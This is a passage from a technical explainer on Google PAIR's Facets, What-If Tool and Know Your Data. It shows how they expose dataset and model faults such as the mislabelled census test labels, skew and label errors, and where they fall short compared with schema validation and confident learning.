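# Facets, the What-If Tool and Know Your Data: what Google's no-code inspection tools show about datasets and models, and what they miss

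## The three tools and the problem they were built for

Facets, the What-If Tool and Know Your Data are visual tools for inspecting machine learning datasets and models. A model is a program that learns to make predictions from recorded examples. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) released the tools between 2017 and 2021. Facets and Know Your Data display datasets, while the What-If Tool displays a dataset together with a model's predictions on it. Users work with menus and charts instead of writing analysis code.

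Engineers usually judge a model by its errors on test data, which they keep back during training, but a low error rate can be misleading. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a software engineer who was comparing two versions of a model that predicted a patient's health measurement from an earlier measurement and the time since. A bug in the code that prepared the first version's data had swapped the first and last measurements. The same code had prepared both the training data and the test data, so the model learned the swapped task and passed a test on it. "The model was just solving a different problem," the engineer said. The bug came to light because the first version's predictions, shown on the screen, were almost always higher than the second's.

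Looking for faults of this kind used to require "custom, one-off code" for each model, according to *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018), the post that launched the tool. Writing such code is slow and excludes anyone who does not program. Software engineers also tend to debug the program first when a system misbehaves, and they rarely get to look at their training data at all, Viegas and Wattenberg (2021) report in their talk *Data visualization and designing AI*. The two speakers, both leaders of PAIR, had the motto of debugging the data first.

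### The census data and the basic terms

Google's demonstrations of Facets and the What-If Tool repeatedly use one public dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), also called Adult. Barry Becker extracted its 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database. Each record describes one person over 16, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year.

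Each record is called an example, or a data point in the What-If Tool. A feature is one recorded property of an example and corresponds to a column of the table. There are 14 features, including age, education, occupation, hours worked per week and capital gains. The label, or ground truth, is the recorded answer that the model should learn to give, here "more than $50,000" or "$50,000 or less". The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* gives the usual split of 32,561 records in the training set, from which a model learns, and 16,281 in the test set, on which its makers then score it.

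A classifier is a model that sorts examples into classes. Wexler and colleagues trained one, a neural network, on the census data. It gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for the positive class, "more than $50,000", and a threshold turns that score into a "yes" or "no". One person scored 0.336, which was a "no" at the default threshold of 0.5 but would have been a "yes" at 0.3.

A confusion matrix counts the examples by true label and by predicted label. About 24% of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000, so take 100 people in that proportion and an imaginary model that picks out 20 of them as high earners, 15 of them rightly:

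| | Predicted: more than $50,000 | Predicted: $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Actually more than $50,000 | 15 | 9 |
| Actually $50,000 or less | 5 | 71 |

The model is right about 86 of the 100 people, an accuracy of 86%. That is close to the best of the early classifiers listed by the University of Toronto, which had an error of about 14%. But the model misses 9 of the 24 high earners, more than a third. A program that answered "no" for everybody would still be 76% accurate and would find no high earners. The five people in the lower left cell are false positives and the nine in the upper right are false negatives, and a single accuracy figure counts both kinds of mistake together.

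The 86% figure also combines results for different kinds of people. A slice, or subgroup, is the set of examples that share a value of one feature (all the women) or a combination of values (all the Black women). Most of the nine missed earners could belong to one small slice, and the figure would still be 86%. To check, someone has to think of which slices to examine and then make a separate confusion matrix for each.

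### Facets

PAIR announced itself on 10 July 2017 and released Facets, the first of the three tools, the same day. Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) gave the reason in *PAIR*: machine learning has a greater need than ordinary software engineering to debug data as well as code. A week later, Wexler (2017) described the tool in more detail in *Facets* and credited it to Mahima Pushkarna, Jimbo Wilson and himself, with input from Google's Big Picture visualization team.

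Facets needs only a dataset, not a model. It has two parts, which open-source users can put in a web page or a notebook, a document that combines code and its results. Facets Overview shows each feature in a row with summary statistics and a small chart of how its values are distributed. If the user loads two datasets, such as the census training and test sets, Overview draws both in the same chart in different colours. It shows suspicious figures, such as a high percentage of zeros, in red. The user can sort the features to list first those with the most uneven distributions or those that differ most between the two datasets.

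Facets Dive draws every example as a separate item, whereas Overview shows no individual people. Each item is a dot or, for image data, a thumbnail. The user chooses which features determine an item's column, row and colour. In his demonstration, Wexler put all 16,281 people from the census test set on one screen, coloured them by family relationship, split them into columns by age and then divided them again by marital status. The user can also zoom in to a single record.

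Dive draws every example, which limits how many it can handle. Google PAIR, in the notes that accompany the code, puts its capacity at up to tens of thousands of examples. That is ample for the census data, but Wexler opens the post by observing that machine-learning datasets can contain hundreds of millions. Dive can hold only about one in ten thousand examples from a dataset that large, and a fault that affects a handful of records will most likely fall outside the sample. The limit follows from a deliberate choice to run the tool in the user's browser. In the public demonstration of Facets, the data never leave the user's computer. Wexler and colleagues point out that confidential data often may not be sent to a remote server, so a tool that needed one would be useless to the teams that hold such data.

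### The What-If Tool

Google launched the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018. Wexler's launch post credits Pushkarna with the interface design and Wilson with the changes to Facets. Tolga Bolukbasi, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas wrote the 2019 paper with all three. Viégas and Wattenberg recall that the idea came from a simulated bank they had put on the web, where visitors set the credit score that two groups of imaginary applicants needed for a loan. It spread widely, and a criminal justice department in the United States wrote to ask whether it could have something similar for its own systems. The two then set out to build a tool that did the same with real models.

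The What-If Tool first appeared inside TensorBoard, the web dashboard of TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building models. A notebook version followed. The package index piwheels dates version 1.0.0 of one notebook package, *witwidget-gpu*, to 1 April 2019. Google also connected the tool to its paid cloud service, and it came preinstalled in the service's TensorFlow notebooks, according to Google's *Introducing the What-If Tool for Cloud AI Platform models*.

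The What-If Tool takes a trained model and a set of examples supplied by the user. Google PAIR's *A Tour of the What-If Tool* describes its three tabs. The Datapoint Editor opens first and shows all the loaded examples. Clicking one shows its feature values and the model's score, and the user can change a value and run the model again. For a binary classifier, the second tab, Performance and Fairness, shows the accuracy and confusion matrix for each slice of the data, along with threshold sliders and presets that adjust the thresholds to meet a chosen fairness criterion. The third tab summarises the features of the loaded data.

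Much of the What-If Tool comes from Facets. The Datapoint Editor displays examples in Facets Dive, and the third tab builds on Facets Overview. The tool adds the model's output as another property for arranging the examples. If the user puts the true label on one axis and the predicted label on the other, Dive becomes a confusion matrix that shows the individual examples in each cell, not just a count. When two models are loaded, the opening view plots one model's score against the other's. In the census demonstration, Wexler and colleagues used this view to compare their neural network with a simple linear classifier on 500 test records. The points far from the diagonal were the people on whom the two models disagreed.

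Google's figures for how much data the tool can hold differ somewhat. Wexler and colleagues estimated that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data with 10 to 100 features, or about 2,000 small images of 78 by 64 pixels. Google PAIR's *Getting Started in Notebooks* gives a limit on the order of 10,000 examples. In January 2021, *WIT 1.8.0 launched* (Wexler, 2021) announced a tenfold increase, to "hundreds of thousands" of rows for simple tables. This implies an earlier limit in the tens of thousands, closer to the notebook guide's figure than to the paper's. For images, Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a limit of only a few hundred, depending on their size. The whole census dataset fits within most of these limits, but an ordinary collection of photographs is too large.

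### Know Your Data

The third tool, Know Your Data, was built for image datasets. Google announced it in May 2021 at I/O, its annual developer conference. TensorFlow (2021), in its recap of the conference, described it as a tool for "images and text", but the public version was narrower. Díaz and Denton (2021), in *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, wrote that August that it supported only a small set of image datasets. Aditya, in *Know Your Data*, a launch-time listing on Product Hunt, put the number at 71. Díaz and Denton worked in Google's Ethical AI team and carried out their case study with Alex Hanna.

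Users of Know Your Data pick a dataset from Google's catalogue rather than supplying their own. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Introduces Its Dataset Exploration Tool* says the tool was meant to help users find out whether data are corrupted, sensitive, balanced or missing something, such as enough photographs taken in daylight. The tool displays the images, which users can filter and group by signals, meaning any property the tool can sort by. Some signals come with the dataset, such as the captions people wrote for each picture. Google's Cloud Vision image-recognition service computes others, which lets users sort pictures by properties nobody recorded, but these signals are a model's predictions and can be wrong. The relations tab tabulates pairs of signals and marks those that occur together more or less often than expected by chance.

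Dataset size was less of an obstacle for Know Your Data than for the other two tools. Díaz and Denton examined COCO Captions, a dataset of over 300,000 images with five captions each, some 150 times the number of small images that Wexler and colleagues could load into the What-If Tool. Know Your Data was limited instead by which datasets were in its catalogue. According to Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the project, the public code repository contains only the website and the user documentation. A team could run the Facets code on its own photographs, but Google seems to have published nothing that would let a team do the same with Know Your Data.

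### What "black box" and "no-code" mean

Wexler and colleagues call the What-If Tool a black-box tool, meaning that it uses only a model's inputs and outputs and has no access to the calculations in between. It therefore works the same way on a neural network as on a linear classifier, and an investigator can use it to test a model whose owner will not disclose its workings, as long as the investigator can query the model. The tool can show that a person's score rises with age, but not which part of the model makes it rise. Notebook users can partly work around this by using another method to calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction and passing those figures to the tool, which displays them beside the score.

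The no-code claim needs more qualification. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* describes exploration with "absolutely no code required", but the setup it gives requires the user to run the model on a server program called TensorFlow Serving and store the examples in TensorFlow's own file format. Even the ready-made census demonstration involves installing Docker, a system for running packaged software, and typing a long command. The notebook version accepts any model that Python can query, but if the model is not a supported type, the user must write a Python function that takes a list of examples and returns a list of scores. *What-If Tool 1.7 release and redesigned website* (2020) announced the same option for TensorBoard. A user with no model to connect can load a dataset with stored predictions, but can't use the functions that need to rerun the model.

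"No-code" describes the work that begins once the model and the data are in place. Before that, someone, usually a programmer, has to train the model, prepare the examples and connect the two. Wexler and colleagues at PAIR had at first hoped to reach data journalists, activists and civil society groups. After testing the What-If Tool with a variety of users, they narrowed the audience to people with some experience of machine learning, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers. Facets needs less setup because it requires only a table, and Know Your Data needs even less.

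The most likely users of the What-If Tool were therefore people who could program, and they could have written the same charts themselves, as Viegas and Wattenberg acknowledge of Facets. The case for the tools depends on whether looking at data and models this way helped people find faults they had missed before. The remaining questions are what they found and what kinds of fault none of these views could have shown them.

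## Comparing the distributions of training and test data

Facets Overview uses a Python package to calculate statistics for each feature before it draws anything. The browser needs only these statistics, so Dive's limit on the number of examples does not apply. According to the package documentation, *facets overview*, the package can process only datasets that fit in the computer's memory, but a separate project can spread the work over many machines for larger datasets.

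### What each row shows

Overview puts numeric features, such as age, in one table and categorical features, such as occupation, in another. Each numeric row shows the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread), and the percentages of missing values and zeros. Each categorical row shows the number of different values, the most frequent value and the average text length. Missing values and zeros can trigger the red warnings. According to PAIR, so can a distribution that differs greatly between datasets.

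A chart at the end of each row shows the distribution. For numbers, the default is a histogram with ten columns of equal width, but the user can switch to deciles, the points that divide the sorted values into ten equal groups. For a categorical feature with up to 20 different values, Overview draws one column per value. Above 20, it draws a cumulative line, which starts at the share of the most frequent value and climbs to 100% as it adds the others. The line starts steeply if a few values account for most of the data, and is a straight diagonal if all values are equally common, often because every value is unique. TensorFlow's guide to checking data with Facets lists two mistakes that produce a straight diagonal: storing dates and times as text, and leaving row numbers in the table as a feature.

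Since the census training set is twice the size of the test set, its columns in a shared chart are about twice as tall even where the distributions match. A checkbox converts the counts to percentages of each dataset. TensorFlow (2018) used this checkbox to compare fares on two days, one with half as many records as the other. The quantile view then showed similar distributions on both days, apart from an outlier on the first.

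The What-If Tool's Features tab builds on Facets Overview and adds rows for the model's outputs. PAIR's *Features Overview* explains that the tab treats these outputs as further columns of the dataset, so the user sees how the predicted classes and scores are distributed. If the user has named the label, another row shows how many predictions were correct. But the tab summarises a single loaded dataset, and its sort menu has no option for distance between datasets, so comparing training and test data directly requires Facets Overview.

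### How Overview ranks the features

Some datasets have hundreds of features, and few people will read them all with equal care. Overview can list the features in their original order, alphabetically, by the number of missing or zero values, or by non-uniformity. With two or more datasets, it can also sort them by distribution distance.

The documentation names entropy as the measure of non-uniformity. If pᵢ is the share of examples with value i, the standard formula for entropy is:

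H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every example has the same value and highest when all values are equally common. A feature split 50/50 between two values has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90/10 split has 0.47. Sorting by non-uniformity puts features with low entropy first. The order is only a guide to where to look, because unevenly distributed data may be accurate. TensorFlow advises users to suspect a bug when a feature always has the same value, and also suggests reversing the order to find features whose values are too evenly distributed.

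For distribution distance, the documentation names a "chi-square test for shape". Porter (2008), in *Testing Consistency of Two Histograms*, defines a statistic under that name, and Facets presumably uses the same one or something close to it. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the numbers of examples with value i in the two datasets, and U and V the total numbers of examples:

χ² = Σ (uᵢ/U − vᵢ/V)² / (uᵢ/U² + vᵢ/V²)

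The numerator is the squared difference between the two shares. The denominator estimates how large it would be by chance, so a given difference adds more when it is based on many examples. A value that occurs in neither dataset adds nothing.

Suppose 24% of people in the census training set and 25% in the test set were high earners. With 32,561 training examples and 16,281 test examples, the formula gives about 5.8. For a feature with two values, datasets drawn from the same source would average about 1, so 5.8 is larger than chance would usually produce, but a difference of one percentage point would hardly matter to most users. Ten times as many examples with the same percentages would give 58, so a high figure can result from a large difference or just a large dataset.

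The statistic also tends to rise with the number of values a feature has. Chance alone produces an average of about one less than the number of values, or 39 for a feature with 40 values. If Overview sorts by the raw statistic, a harmless feature with 40 values will usually rank above the label, which has a real one-point difference. Porter also warns that when few examples fall in each column, a test that relies on the usual chi-square probabilities can miss differences that are obvious to the eye. He compared several tests and found that none performed best in every situation.

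### The full stop in the census labels

The best-documented discovery made with Overview is an extra full stop in the labels of the census test set. In the post that introduced Facets, Wexler loaded the training and test sets and sorted the categorical features by distance, which put the label first. People with lower incomes had the label "<=50K" in the training data and "<=50K." in the test data. The mismatch was visible in both the chart and the column that gives each dataset's most frequent value.

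A person reading the two files would probably read the labels as the same answer, but a program that compares text treats them as different. Porter's formula adds the full count of any value that occurs in only one dataset to the distance. No label occurs in both datasets, so the distance is 48,842, which is the total number of records in the two sets and the highest distance possible.

Wexler pointed out that nobody could correctly evaluate a model trained and tested on these files. If the evaluation code compares the model's answer with the label as text, every answer counts as wrong and the accuracy is 0%, which an engineer would notice at once. The error is harder to notice if the code first turns the labels into numbers, with 1 for exactly ">50K" and 0 for anything else. Every person in the test set then counts as a low earner, so a program that answered "no" for everybody would score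 100%. The imaginary model that picked out 20 high earners in 100 people would score 80%, because the code would count all 20 as mistakes and the other 80 answers as correct. Its true accuracy was 86%, so 80% would look like an ordinary, slightly disappointing result.

Overview suits this kind of fault well because the mistake affects every record, it changes the values of a single column, and the other dataset provides a correct version for comparison. The user can find the fault without first guessing what might be wrong.

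### Imbalance, test skew and serving skew

To interpret other suspicious charts, it helps to distinguish imbalance from skew. A dataset is imbalanced when some values are much more common than others, whereas skew is a difference between two datasets that should match. The terms are easy to confuse because PAIR's own tutorial, *Exploring Features Overview To Identify Biases*, uses "data skew" for an imbalance in the census data, where the ratio of men to women is more than 2:1. Splitting such a dataset at random produces training and test sets with about the same ratio, so Overview will show a close match.

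The capital-gains column has the most striking imbalance in the census data. Wexler and colleagues found that 90% of its values were zero, while a small number ranged up to 100,000. Overview marks the percentage of zeros in red. The histogram has ten bars of equal width, and the first covers 0 to 10,000, so it combines all the zeros with gains of a few thousand dollars. The other bars are barely visible unless the user switches to a logarithmic scale. The decile chart is no clearer, because nearly all of its marks fall on zero.

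The zeros behind the red figure may be accurate, because most people may have had no capital gains to report, or they may stand for answers that nobody recorded. PAIR mentions the first explanation and says a team could leave the zeros alone, replace them with a typical value or remove those people from the training data. Replacing real zeros would invent income for most of the dataset, while keeping false ones would train the model on incorrect data. The choice depends on how the census collected the figures, which the chart cannot show.

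Training and test data usually come from the same source, so a large difference between them suggests a fault in how someone divided or prepared them. This skew affects the score that a team reports for its model. Training data can also differ from serving data, the inputs that a model receives once it is in operation, which affects the people who use the model. According to TensorFlow, this mismatch is commonly caused by a team training on a different collection because it had too little of the data it wanted, or by a faulty sampling method that picked out an unrepresentative part of the serving data.

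A good match between training and test data doesn't show that either resembles serving data, since both sets may be equally out of date. Overview can compare serving data too, but only if someone has recorded them. Wexler and colleagues describe a production bug that dropped a feature at serving time, which a researcher found by probing the model rather than comparing charts. Comparing training and test data would not have exposed the swapped health measurements in the patient model either, because the swap affected both sets alike.

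### Values that are absent

PAIR relied on knowledge from outside the dataset to judge the census sex ratio. The chart shows one column more than twice as tall as the other, and the viewer already knows that the population is split roughly in half. Groups that are missing from the dataset entirely are harder to notice because the chart has no column for them.

Wexler and colleagues cite a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on software that classifies faces by gender. The report examined whether ethnicity affected the results, using country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity. Its data came from ten locations, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean, although both regions have large Black populations. Wexler and colleagues use the case to argue for charting a dataset's features, since a chart can show which values the data contain when the accompanying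 description does not.

The chart would help, but less than the example suggests. Overview would draw a column for each of the ten locations, with no empty space for Nigeria or Jamaica. The count of missing values would not reveal their absence either, because it records blank cells, and every photograph could have its location filled in. A viewer thinking about ethnicity would notice the gap when reading the ten names, but someone checking for blank cells or uneven columns would find nothing wrong, especially if the ten locations had similar numbers of photographs.

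Comparing training and test data reveals a value missing from one set only if the other contains it. If the test set included Kenyan photographs and the training set had none, the chart would have a column in only one colour. If both sets came from the same ten locations, none of them in Kenya, the chart would not reveal the gap.

### When every chart matches

Overview examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a fault even when no value is absent and every column is correct. Take a dataset with one feature and one label, each of which is "yes" for half the examples. In the training data the feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. In the test data it agrees only 10% of the time. For every 100 examples, the counts are:

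| Feature | Label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 45 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 45 |
| No | No | 45 | 5 |

Overview counts the values in each column separately, so its charts don't show how the feature relates to the label. The training and test datasets each have 50 examples with "yes" for the feature and 50 with "yes" for the label. The charts are therefore identical, the distribution distances are zero and no figure is red. But the best rule a model could learn from the training data is to predict that the label matches the feature. That rule is right for 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples.

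The example is extreme, but in general the separate totals for two features do not determine how the features combine. If both are split 50/50, their values could match in anywhere from 0% to 100% of rows and the two charts would look the same. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of charts. Fifteen yes-or-no columns, as many as the census features and label together, give 15 charts but 32,768 possible combinations of values.

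The model's outputs would not reveal the problem either. The model would answer "yes" half the time in both datasets, so the prediction row in the What-If Tool's Features tab would look the same for each. Only the row for correct predictions would change, from 90% to 10%. An ordinary accuracy test would already have shown that drop, and the row does not explain it. If the reversal happened after release, when the model was receiving unlabeled data, there would be no accuracy figure to reveal it.

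A user can work around this in Overview by adding a column that records whether the feature and the label agree. With 1,000 examples in each dataset, the distance for the new column would be 1,280, compared with zero for each of the two original columns. But the user has to suspect that particular pair first or try every pair. Fifteen columns make 105 pairs, which a program could easily check, but a person looking at charts probably wouldn't. Checking every pair could still miss a fault that involves three columns at once.

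### TensorFlow Data Validation

Overview also depends on somebody opening it, so a system that receives new data every day would need someone to look at every feature every day. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue that input errors can cancel out any gains in a model's speed or accuracy, and that teams should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm. Colyer, in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, reports that Google's pipelines were validating petabytes of data a day, far more than anyone could inspect by eye.

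Google released the software behind those checks as an open-source library, TensorFlow Data Validation. The library calculates the same kind of statistics that Overview displays and stores them in the same format, so a user can view them in Facets. It can also divide the calculation among many machines. The main addition is a schema, a written description of correct data that lists the features that should be present, their types, how often each may be missing and which values are allowed.

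In an example from TensorFlow's introductory guide, the schema lists the allowed values for a feature called payment_type, and a new dataset contains an unlisted value, "Prcard", in fewer than 1% of cases. The library reports an anomaly, and the user either adds "Prcard" to the list or corrects the data. A value that rare could easily go unnoticed in a bar chart. If the schema came from the training data, the same check would catch the full stop in the census labels, because no label in the test set would be on the list.

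A schema can also set limits on skew and on drift, the library's term for a change between successive batches of training data, such as those from two different days. For categorical features, one available measure is the L-infinity distance, the largest difference in share for any single value:

L∞ = maxᵢ |uᵢ/U − vᵢ/V|

In the guide's example, the share of payments with the value "Cash" differs by about 4.4 percentage points between training and serving data. This exceeds the 1-point limit, so the library raises an alarm and names "Cash" as the value with the biggest difference. Unlike the chi-square statistic, this distance does not grow with the size of the dataset. But it can miss a change spread over many values. If a feature has 100 equally common values, and the shares of half of them rise by 0.5 points while the rest fall by 0.5, no value reaches the 1-point limit, although a quarter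 of the data has in effect moved from one set of values to the other.

For numeric features the library uses an approximation of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also works for categories. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the two shares of value i, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the standard formula is:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. Because the measure adds up the differences across all values, it can detect a widespread change that the L-infinity distance misses.

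Someone still has to choose the limits, which according to TensorFlow takes experiment and knowledge of the field. Limits that are too strict produce false alarms, which teams may learn to ignore. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested a new validation method at a large technology company. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were genuine, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. An increase that large is possible only where more than half of the earlier method's alarms were false.

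The library can write a first version of the schema by examining existing data. This saves work, but any fault in those data can become part of the definition of correct data. TensorFlow strongly advises users to review the result. A schema based on the ten locations in the NIST report would list only those ten as allowed values, and nothing would prompt the user to add an African country. Checking new data against the schema would still flag the first photograph from Kenya as an anomaly, warning the user that the model may be processing photographs of people unlike those in its training data.

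Automatic checks of one feature at a time also find no difference in the example where every chart matches, because the L-infinity distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are zero for both the feature and the label. But the library can calculate statistics for separate slices of the data. In Google Cloud's exercise *Inspecting a Dataset for Bias using TensorFlow Data Validation and Facets Overview*, students examine how labels are distributed within subgroups of a collection of online comments. Slicing by label would expose the reversal, since among examples labelled "yes", the feature is "yes" 90% of the time in the training set and 10% in the test set. However, the user has to request that slice, and both datasets need labels, which serving data usually lack.

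## Inspecting individual examples and their labels

Facets Dive can show how two columns combine, which Overview's separate charts cannot. In the example where every chart matched, a user could split the dots into rows by the feature and into columns by the label. Most of the training examples would fall in the cells where the feature and the label agree, and most of the test examples in the cells where they differ. The user still has to choose that pair of columns, but can easily switch to another pair from a menu.

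### Arranging the examples

Dive can sort examples into rows and columns, plot them on a scatterplot with numeric features as the axes, or draw a separate scatterplot for each group. When the groups are based on a numeric feature, they cover ranges of equal width. The What-If Tool makes ten groups by default, according to Wexler and colleagues, so ages from 20 to 70 would be split into five-year groups. A text label on each item can show one more feature.

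Facets users can arrange examples by a model's predictions too, if they store the predictions in a column of the table. What-If Tool users can also colour a classifier's examples by whether the model was right. If the model predicts a number, they can arrange examples by the error or by its absolute value. The choice matters because positive and negative errors cancel out when averaged. If one prediction is 10 too high and another is 10 too low, the average error is zero but the average absolute error is 10.

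### The frog labelled "cat"

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Wexler loaded it into Dive, using the photographs as markers, and arranged them in rows by label and in columns by a model's prediction. This produced a 100-cell confusion matrix, with the pictures whose label and prediction matched in the ten cells on the diagonal. In the cell for pictures labelled "cat" that the model had classified as frogs, Wexler found one that really was a frog, so its label was wrong. A matrix showing only counts would have included it among the model's errors.

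The arrangement helped by giving Wexler fewer pictures to look at. If a model is right about 94% of 10,000 pictures, the other 600 average fewer than seven per cell across 90 cells. A frog is also easy to spot among a few cats. Wexler presents the discovery as a "fun fact" and does not report how many other labels he checked. One wrong label in 10,000 changes a model's measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so the mislabeled frog is little evidence of the quality of CIFAR-10 as a whole.

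### The Quick, Draw! sketches

Quick, Draw! is an online game in which players sketch an everyday object and a neural network tries to identify it within 20 seconds. Wexler used Dive to display many sketches of faces, coloured by whether the network had recognised them. Recognition was related to the number of strokes in a sketch and the number of points that made up the strokes. He gives no figure for the strength of the relationship, and the chart alone does not explain it. The label records what the player was asked to draw, so a sketch with very few strokes could be a good simple face that the network failed to recognise, or one that the player never finished. Zooming in on the sketch would often show which it was.

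Google also used the sketches to study differences between countries. By August 2017, twenty million people in 100 countries had made 800 million sketches, and Google was releasing the first 50 million (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017, *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset*). To compare drawing styles, Google's researchers and the artist Kyle McDonald overlaid thousands of sketches. Cats, trees, rainbows and skulls often looked alike across countries. But chairs faced forward in some places and sideways in others, mug handles pointed in opposite directions, and sandwiches ranged from clear shapes to a jumble of lines.

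These comparisons came from the overlaid images, while Facets showed how many sketches each country had contributed. When Jana and Lovejoy used it to group sketches of faces from 94 countries by country, the United States and Europe dominated, as they expected for a game available only in English. Brazil and Thailand were better represented than most other countries where English is not the main language. Dive could hold only about one in a thousand of the released sketches. That is enough to show which countries dominate, but a country with few players might hardly appear.

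The researchers also examined more than 115,000 sketches of shoes and found that most resembled a sneaker, the only style the network had learned to recognise as a shoe. Every label could have been correct, so checking labels would not have helped. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because a test set from the same collection would also be mostly sneakers. In a confusion matrix made of the sketches, the few boots and high heels would lie outside the "correct" cell for shoes, where a viewer could see what they had in common.

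### Why the swapped measurements passed every test

The software engineer who found the swapped patient measurements first noticed that the two versions' predictions differed, but this did not show which version was wrong. The engineer then used each version's training data to plot the target, the value that the model should predict, against the patient's first measurement. In the first version's data, the target was almost always higher than the first measurement. The engineer had not expected this pattern and did not see it in the second version's data, and an investigation then uncovered the swap.

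An invented example shows why the usual error measures had looked reasonable. Suppose the measurement normally falls by 10 between visits, and one patient goes from 80 to 70. The input should be 80 and the target 70, but the bug swaps them, so the model learns to add 10. The bug also affected the test data and the validation data, which engineers use to tune a model, so adding 10 gives the right answer there too, and the measured error is close to zero. For a new patient who measures 80 today, the model predicts 90, but the true value will be about 70, so the prediction is wrong by about 20.

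The engineer had a second version to compare, built with slightly different code. If both had contained the bug, their predictions would probably have agreed, and the engineer would have had no reason to look further. The odd pattern would still have appeared in the plot of the targets, but only someone who knew how the measurement normally changes would have noticed it.

### When the model agrees with a wrong label

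Wexler found the frog because the model's prediction differed from its label. If the model had also predicted "cat", the picture would have been among the hundreds of correctly classified cats, which Wexler would have had no particular reason to check. A model can learn to repeat a labelling mistake that appears often enough in its training data.

Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing the labels of the CIFAR-10 test set with an earlier collection of about 50 human votes per image. For about 80 of the 10,000 images (0.8%), the most common vote differed from the label. A typical classifier in the study disagreed with only 47% of these wrong labels. In a display like Wexler's, about 38 of the 80 images would therefore be off the diagonal, and about 42 would be in the "correct" cells.

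Checking the model's apparent mistakes still finds wrong labels much more efficiently than checking random pictures. Guo found that 5.0% to 6.5% of the apparent mistakes made by classifiers with 92% to 94.5% accuracy were due to wrong labels. A person checking them would find one wrong label in every 15 to 20 pictures, compared with one in 125 in the whole test set.

The viewer also has to recognise what is in the picture. ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, contains a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" that shows a sidewinder, an American snake that a non-expert can hardly tell from the viper. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, confirmed the mistake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A viewer could have looked at this picture in Dive without noticing that the label was wrong.

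### Automatic detection of label errors

Software can rank the suspicious labels so that nobody has to search a grid for them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten datasets with a method called confident learning. It needs a model's probability for every class, and the model must not have trained on the example in question. From these probabilities, the method estimates how often examples of each true class receive each label, and therefore how many labels are wrong in total. It then ranks the examples by a margin:

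margin = p(given label) − highest p(any other label)

If a model gives the frog a probability of 0.05 for "cat" and 0.90 for "frog", the margin is −0.85, which puts the picture near the top of the list of likely errors. An ordinary cat with 0.95 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog" has a margin of 0.93. The method flags the examples with the lowest margins, as many as the number of errors it estimated. It assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, so it treats a blurred photograph of a tiger as no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

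The method flagged 275 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Northcutt and colleagues showed each one to five paid online workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. This confirmed 54 errors, or 0.54% of the test set, and the other 221 flags were false alarms. A majority of workers chose the model's alternative label for only 18 of the 54 errors, and there was no majority for 32, so mistakes as clear as the frog were a minority. The estimated error rate for Quick, Draw! was much higher, at about 10% of 50 million sketches, based on workers' checks of 2,500 flagged sketches.

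These figures are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the 50,000 validation images. Northcutt and colleagues then had experts examine a random sample of the unflagged images, and they judged 16% of them mislabelled. That put the true rate nearer 20%. However, more than half of the errors in the unflagged images were in pictures that showed both the object named by the given label and the one the model suggested. Excluding such pictures, the experts' figures imply a rate of about 9%.

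A more accurate model is not always better at exposing wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 models on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the original wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models also learn the labellers' habits. Part of the reversal may come from how they selected the pictures, since a ResNet-50 had flagged them and similar networks probably tended to make the same predictions.

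Confident learning in this form also expects one label per example. In other datasets, the label is a set of boxes around objects or an outline of each one, and a missing box doesn't show up as an image in the wrong cell of a confusion matrix. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a detector for such datasets, trained to find three kinds of error that were deliberately added to the labels. The detector outperformed existing methods on both real and simulated errors.

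### What people and newer models add

The most thorough way to find errors that a model has learned to repeat is to have people relabel everything. Volkov and colleagues did this for the ImageNet validation set with seven trained annotators, who drew boxes around the objects and could see suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images contained objects from more than one class, which a confusion matrix with one true label per image cannot represent. While working, the annotators had to revise the rules to settle questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and the team concluded that one pass through a dataset this large is not enough.

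Guo used these new labels to test a different approach, which is to look only at images that many models get wrong. If f is the share of images selected, θ the share of those with a wrong label, and π the share of wrong labels in the whole set, the share of all wrong labels that the selection catches is:

c = θf / π

The last column of this table applies the formula to Guo's figures, which put π at 11.1%:

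| Images examined | Number | Share with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation images | 50,000 | 11.1% | 100% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | about 12,500 | 28% | about 63% |
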